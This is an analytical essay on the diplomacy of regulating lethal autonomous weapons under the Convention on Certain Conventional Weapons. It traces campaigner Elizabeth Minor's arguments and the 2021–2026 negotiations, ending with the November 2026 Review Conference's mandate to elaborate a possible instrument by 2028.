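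By the end of the 2021 conference, Brazil, Chile and Mexico had jointly said they would consider a path outside the CCW, according to Klare. Human Rights Watch reported that other governments hesitated, some because they feared seeming to undermine talks they had long supported, and some because they doubted the legitimacy of a treaty made outside the UN. Human Rights Watch replied that guiding principle (k) calls the CCW "an" appropriate framework, which leaves room for others, and that the landmine treaty had 164 parties in 2022, against 126 for the CCW. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a blog hosted by Utrecht University, notes a more practical difficulty: the host country bears much of the cost of a stand-alone process, so not every willing government could lead one.

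### The case for keeping the rule

The best defence of consensus is that rules on autonomous weapons will achieve most if they bind the countries that have them, such as the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. These governments can safely take part in the CCW because nobody there can outvote them. A modest text that they accept may protect more people than a strict one that they ignore. Acheson reported that the American delegation made a related point in December 2021, calling it "the essence of multilateralism" to recognise differences and keep working until states can reach consensus.

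The CCW has also produced law in this way. In 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons before armies had deployed them widely. In 2003 they adopted Protocol V, which deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions after a war. China, India, Russia and the United States have all accepted both protocols, but none has joined the treaties on landmines or cluster munitions.

Protocol V was adopted 18 years before the 2021 conference and 23 years before November 2026, so press claims that the CCW has made no new law in 30 years are wrong. They are closer to the truth if they refer only to limits on the weapons themselves. Protocol V is mostly about clearing explosive remnants of war, and the parties last tightened the restrictions on a type of weapon in 1996, when they revised the protocol on mines.

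Neither protocol is a close precedent for autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and Protocol V let them keep every weapon they had. By contrast, Klare wrote that Russia and the United States had ambitious plans to add autonomous weapons to their arsenals. Consensus seems to work when the major powers have little to lose, which is compatible with Minor's second step.

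Her supporters can add that no government needs a veto to protect itself, because a CCW protocol binds only the parties that accept it. But this reply is in tension with the last step of her argument, that a treaty among willing states would also constrain the others. If it would, those other states have a stake in its wording and some reason to insist on a say, and their excuse for blocking it gets stronger the more influence she expects it to have.

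### Can a treaty influence states outside it?

Minor believed that limits on the arms race were ultimately in the interest of all states, including those that resisted them. But a country in an arms race benefits from restraint mainly when its rivals also hold back. A treaty between Austria, Mexico and the Philippines would not show the United States what Russia was building. It would have to influence countries outside it in other ways, such as through stigma, pressure from allies or a shrinking market.

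The older treaties offer some evidence of this. Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned for both, credits the landmine treaty with the destruction of more than 55 million mines, and in 2022 it knew of no reported use of cluster munitions by any state that had joined the 2008 convention. Both findings concern member states. It said only that many of the 47 non-members with stocks of cluster munitions were phasing them out, and gave no number.

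A better example is Textron, the American company that made the CBU-97, the sensor-fuzed bomb in Minor's Rio slides. Although the United States had never joined the convention, Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop producing such weapons, after orders had fallen and political opposition had made export approvals hard to get.

This influence has proved limited in the war in Ukraine. Russia has used both landmines and cluster munitions there on a large scale since 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

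Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were withdrawing from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Minor had predicted that the treaties would influence states outside them, but here Russia, which had joined neither treaty, influenced its neighbours inside them. Five departures are few in a treaty of more than 160 states, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. But the five that left were the countries for which keeping the promise had become hardest, and members of a treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same choice if they came under threat.

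Minor's proposed treaty might be easier to keep in one respect, because it would regulate most autonomous weapons instead of banning them, so a threatened country could hold on to its missile defences. But its ban on systems that target people would be a problem, because her definition covers landmines and the treaty would prohibit the anti-personnel mines that the five governments had just freed themselves to use.

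## 2022 to 2026: the rolling text and the November 2026 mandate

Minor's doubts about the CCW grew after the failed conference, and in April 2023 she told the House of Lords that "no legally or politically binding regulatory outcomes will be achieved in the CCW". She mainly blamed Russia, but thought other states investing in autonomous weapons would also block consensus. The next month, at Russia's request, the GGE excluded campaigners and other observers from the final talks on its report. Moyes and Sohrabi (2023), in *Article 36 Podcast episode 15*, called that report predictably uninspiring.

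In her evidence to the Lords, Minor also made her fullest argument that new law is necessary. She said that humanitarian law gives no guidance on how long a single attack may last or how large an area it may cover, and that autonomous weapons can extend both, which adds to the uncertainty she had described in Rio. She added that the European Union's AI Act and data protection rules had started to protect people from automated decisions in civilian life, but that nothing equivalent existed for war, where the consequences are worst.

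Britain held that existing law was sufficient. Minor called this a holding pattern and predicted that Britain would change its mind once others began negotiating, as earlier British governments had on other weapons. Britain had not changed its position by September 2026, when it asked only for a mandate that would build on the GGE's results. But nobody had started negotiating by then, so her prediction is still untested.

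She also recommended the UN General Assembly as a forum, which includes the states outside the CCW. In 2022 Britain and the United States had endorsed a joint statement there that recognised a combination of prohibitions and regulations as a way forward. The statement reflected real common ground, but opponents of a treaty could endorse it because it did not commit them to one.

The November 2023 mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" was the GGE's first three-year mandate, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government briefing for General Assembly consultations on autonomous weapons. The parties hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024 and kept revising it as the talks went on, so it became known as the rolling text.

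### The statements of August 2024

Minor addressed the GGE for Article 36 on 26 August 2024, and her words appear in the organisation's *No reason to delay negotiations* (2024). She welcomed the rolling text as a good summary of the main obligations and thought the legal rules need not be much longer or very different. Article 36 had also prepared *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), which lists her and Moyes as contacts. It circulated the comments informally to help delegations with their talking points, a practical way for observers to contribute arguments to a debate that only states can decide.

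It is easy to see why she liked the draft. It told states to limit the types of target a weapon could engage, the duration, area and scale of its operation, and the number of its engagements. These are nearly the same limits that she and Moyes had proposed in Rio. She named three gaps:

- **Understanding.** The draft asked for training, instructions and rigorous testing. Article 36 wanted a general requirement that users understand what will trigger the weapon and what surrounds it, with training as one part of that.
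- **Weapons that target people.** The draft prohibited attacks on civilians. Article 36 replied that whether someone is a combatant depends on context and can change, so nobody can encode it in a target profile. It also thought that reviewing data sets for bias was too weak a protection against discriminatory killing, and that only a ban on targeting people would do.
- **Human rights law.** The draft linked human control to international law, "in particular" humanitarian law. Article 36 proposed "including" instead, since control matters just as much under other bodies of law.

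The draft excluded mines from its characterisation of autonomous weapons, the working description used in place of a definition. Article 36's comments noted that mines fit this description but did not press for their inclusion, because other treaties already deal with them. Keeping the exclusion would give countries that have left the landmine treaty one less reason to stay out of a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

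Minor then told the delegates that she expected many useful parts of the text to "not survive the week", and that the CCW would not agree on an instrument. She urged states to use all available forums, particularly the General Assembly.

The week only partly confirmed what she had said. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, reports that the group went through four versions of the characterisation, each weaker than the last. Article 36 had welcomed a reference to weapons that need only "nominal human input" as a guard against bad-faith readings, but the chair dropped it. Panama and Costa Rica complained that they had no part in the consultations behind the new wording. Russia wanted to delete a paragraph requiring the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable", and the United States also opposed the paragraph.

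However, most of what she valued remained in the text after that week. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* lists those four qualities among the draft's useful contents, along with limits on target types, duration, area and scale. The organisation now thought the text was improving, but it still wanted a clear requirement for users to understand their weapons, and more on systems that target people.

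On 27 August 2024 Minor said that decision support systems, which recommend targets to people, were reportedly already contributing to serious civilian harm by eroding human decision-making and reducing people to data points. She agreed with several delegations that these systems are not autonomous weapons, and the treaty she wanted would not solve the problem. In her statement the day before, she had named the targeting tools used in Gaza.

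Some states were promoting the "responsible use" of military AI in other forums, including a political declaration led by the United States and a conference in South Korea. Minor challenged them to say what their criteria were and whether current practice met them. If they could not answer in those forums, she said, governments would need to respond to these tools in some other way. The challenge was fair, but it also shows a limit of her own project, because a treaty with the scope she had just endorsed would leave out some of the military AI she considered most harmful at the time.

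### Scope, and the word "lethal"

Minor had changed employers by the time of her next known statement. On 1 September 2025 she read out Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), which covers the part of the rolling text that describes autonomous weapons. The coalition asked states to keep the description broad and leave any further work on a definition to the negotiations. Minor had given Australia the same answer in 2020. The coalition also wanted to drop the word "lethal", because lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon.

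The dispute over this word was partly about which law should apply. Israel had defended "lethal" in 2024, arguing that including non-lethal force might extend the talks to law enforcement, which it considered outside the CCW's remit. Austria replied that police and others would use these systems too, and that this was a reason to consider human rights law. The 2025 draft kept "lethal" in the name but stated that the word did not restrict which weapons the text covered, a compromise the coalition welcomed.

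Article 36 had worried that the phrase "an integrated combination" in the description might cover only weapons with all their parts in one physical unit. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, largely removes that worry by referring instead to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. But it also requires a system to identify, select and engage a target, whereas the November 2024 draft covered systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" one. On a strict reading, the description might now exclude a weapon that chooses among targets already identified by people.

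The September 2025 statement ended with a call for negotiations, and more governments were beginning to support this. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states declared that week that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the rolling text. Varella's *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026) reports that the number rose to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states and others joined the call.

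### The August 2026 briefing

Stop Killer Robots reported in its August 2026 briefing that 66 of these states were parties to the CCW, one more than the majority Article 8 requires. Formally, they could already have opened a conference on a new protocol without Russia's consent. But a government that is ready to negotiate by agreement may not be willing to open a conference over the objections of major powers.

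The coalition wanted the Review Conference to mandate up to one year of negotiations on a CCW protocol. It told governments that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of procedure or forum.

This is the coalition's position, not a statement by Minor herself, but its emphasis differs from what she said for Article 36 in 2024. She said then that a forum should be able to consider all aspects of the issue, let all states take part on an equal basis, and allow nobody to block progress. In 2026 the coalition insisted only on the last condition, and it mentioned the General Assembly only as a place for states to express support before the Review Conference. Her aim had not changed, and "all available forums" had always included the CCW. The most likely reason for the new emphasis is that the CCW now had a usable draft and dozens of governments willing to work from it.

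The choice of forum affects the content, however. States such as Israel, China and India had argued for limiting the talks to armed conflict, and they could argue the same in negotiations on a CCW protocol. A coalition that accepts the CCW to start quickly may have to give up much of what it wants on human rights law.

### What the expert group adopted

The GGE's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The draft still contained the limits on target type, scale, time, space and number of engagements, and the four qualities that Russia had tried to delete two years earlier, so the text had survived far longer than Minor expected.

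The chair said the group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September. He had "stopped the clock" that day, a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. This may be why The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday.

On the last day, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, the chair explained that the new characterisation depends on what a weapon can do. The group had rejected proposals based on its intended purpose or primary function. A drone that normally flies under remote control would therefore count if it could also find and attack targets by itself. A weapon that picks its targets from a general category, such as tanks, also counts, but the characterisation makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation.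 The scope of this exception depends on how far apart vehicles can spread before they stop being a single target, a question Minor and Moyes had asked in 2020.

The report was weaker than the draft. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. According to the United Nations' transcript, Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. France listed among the missing elements legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical standards for testing, and the practical side of accountability.

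The limit on changing mission parameters seems to have been removed very late. Docherty had praised it on 1 September. On the last day, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters just before the chair suspended the meeting for the final evening's talks.

The draft of November 2024 used the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgement". In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Docherty asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns, but delegates describing the adopted report spoke of "control and human judgement", which was close to the chair's original wording of July 2024.

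The report partly filled one of the three gaps that Minor had identified. The chair said that its measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. The report still lacked a ban on targeting people, though the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had recommended one in a working paper for the session. The text may have got worse on human rights law. Docherty had welcomed a reference to "applicable international law", which is broad enough to include human rights law, but the chair summarised the final requirement as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict".

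States agreed on the text but not on its purpose. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new obligations, and added that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty. The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide "by consensus" on the group's future work. Governments that wanted negotiations had thus agreed to a recommendation that would let any state veto the next decision.

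### The Review Conference of November 2026

States already disagreed about the next mandate at the September meeting. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain "a forum for discussions", and India wanted it to continue deliberating. The United States asked for several years and more sessions, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. France preferred a negotiating mandate but would settle for one everybody could accept. Panama, by contrast, suggested looking at Article 8 and said that if the group was going to repeat the same discussions, it should meet for no more than five days.

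The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, but it ended on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The proposal failed, and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the wording left open whether future measures would be binding.

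The majority on the other side was large, but its size depends on the counting method. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, whereas the coalition's August briefing had put support at 130. The figure of 130 is a running total of countries that have expressed support over the years, while the 98 are probably only those that supported a treaty at the conference. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up just over three-quarters of its membership. Both figures are well above the 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text, so many governments support a treaty in principle without having committed to negotiating from that text.

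Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for states to conclude a treaty by 2026, but they had not begun negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, the founder of the advocacy group Lex International, complained of another two years' delay. The Red Cross repeated its warning that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable and that machines should never make life-and-death decisions.

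Nakamitsu's view has some merit. The 2021 mandate concerned "possible measures" and the 2023 one "elements of an instrument", while the new mandate concerns an instrument itself. States also have an agreed text to work from, which they lacked in 2021. But the 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", and it led to no treaty. A government that wants only voluntary guidelines can take part until 2028 without conceding anything. The coalition had asked for one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, so the result fell well short on both time and legal force.

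Minor's 2024 forecasts have a mixed record. She was too pessimistic about the rolling text, most of which lasted until the final session. Article 36 had also thought agreement on it unlikely. Her forecast that the CCW would not agree on an instrument has held so far, as has the blunter version she gave the Lords. Her explanation looks somewhat incomplete, because the objectors in the GGE accepted a substantive text under the consensus rule. But they did so after late deletions and on terms that let Türkiye deny that the text created any obligation.

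Other campaigners have now reached the conclusion Minor drew in 2022. On the day the conference ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue elsewhere. The governments whose support they would need are less sure. South Africa, which, like Austria, wants a negotiating mandate, had warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW because splitting them among several forums could deepen the divisions between states.
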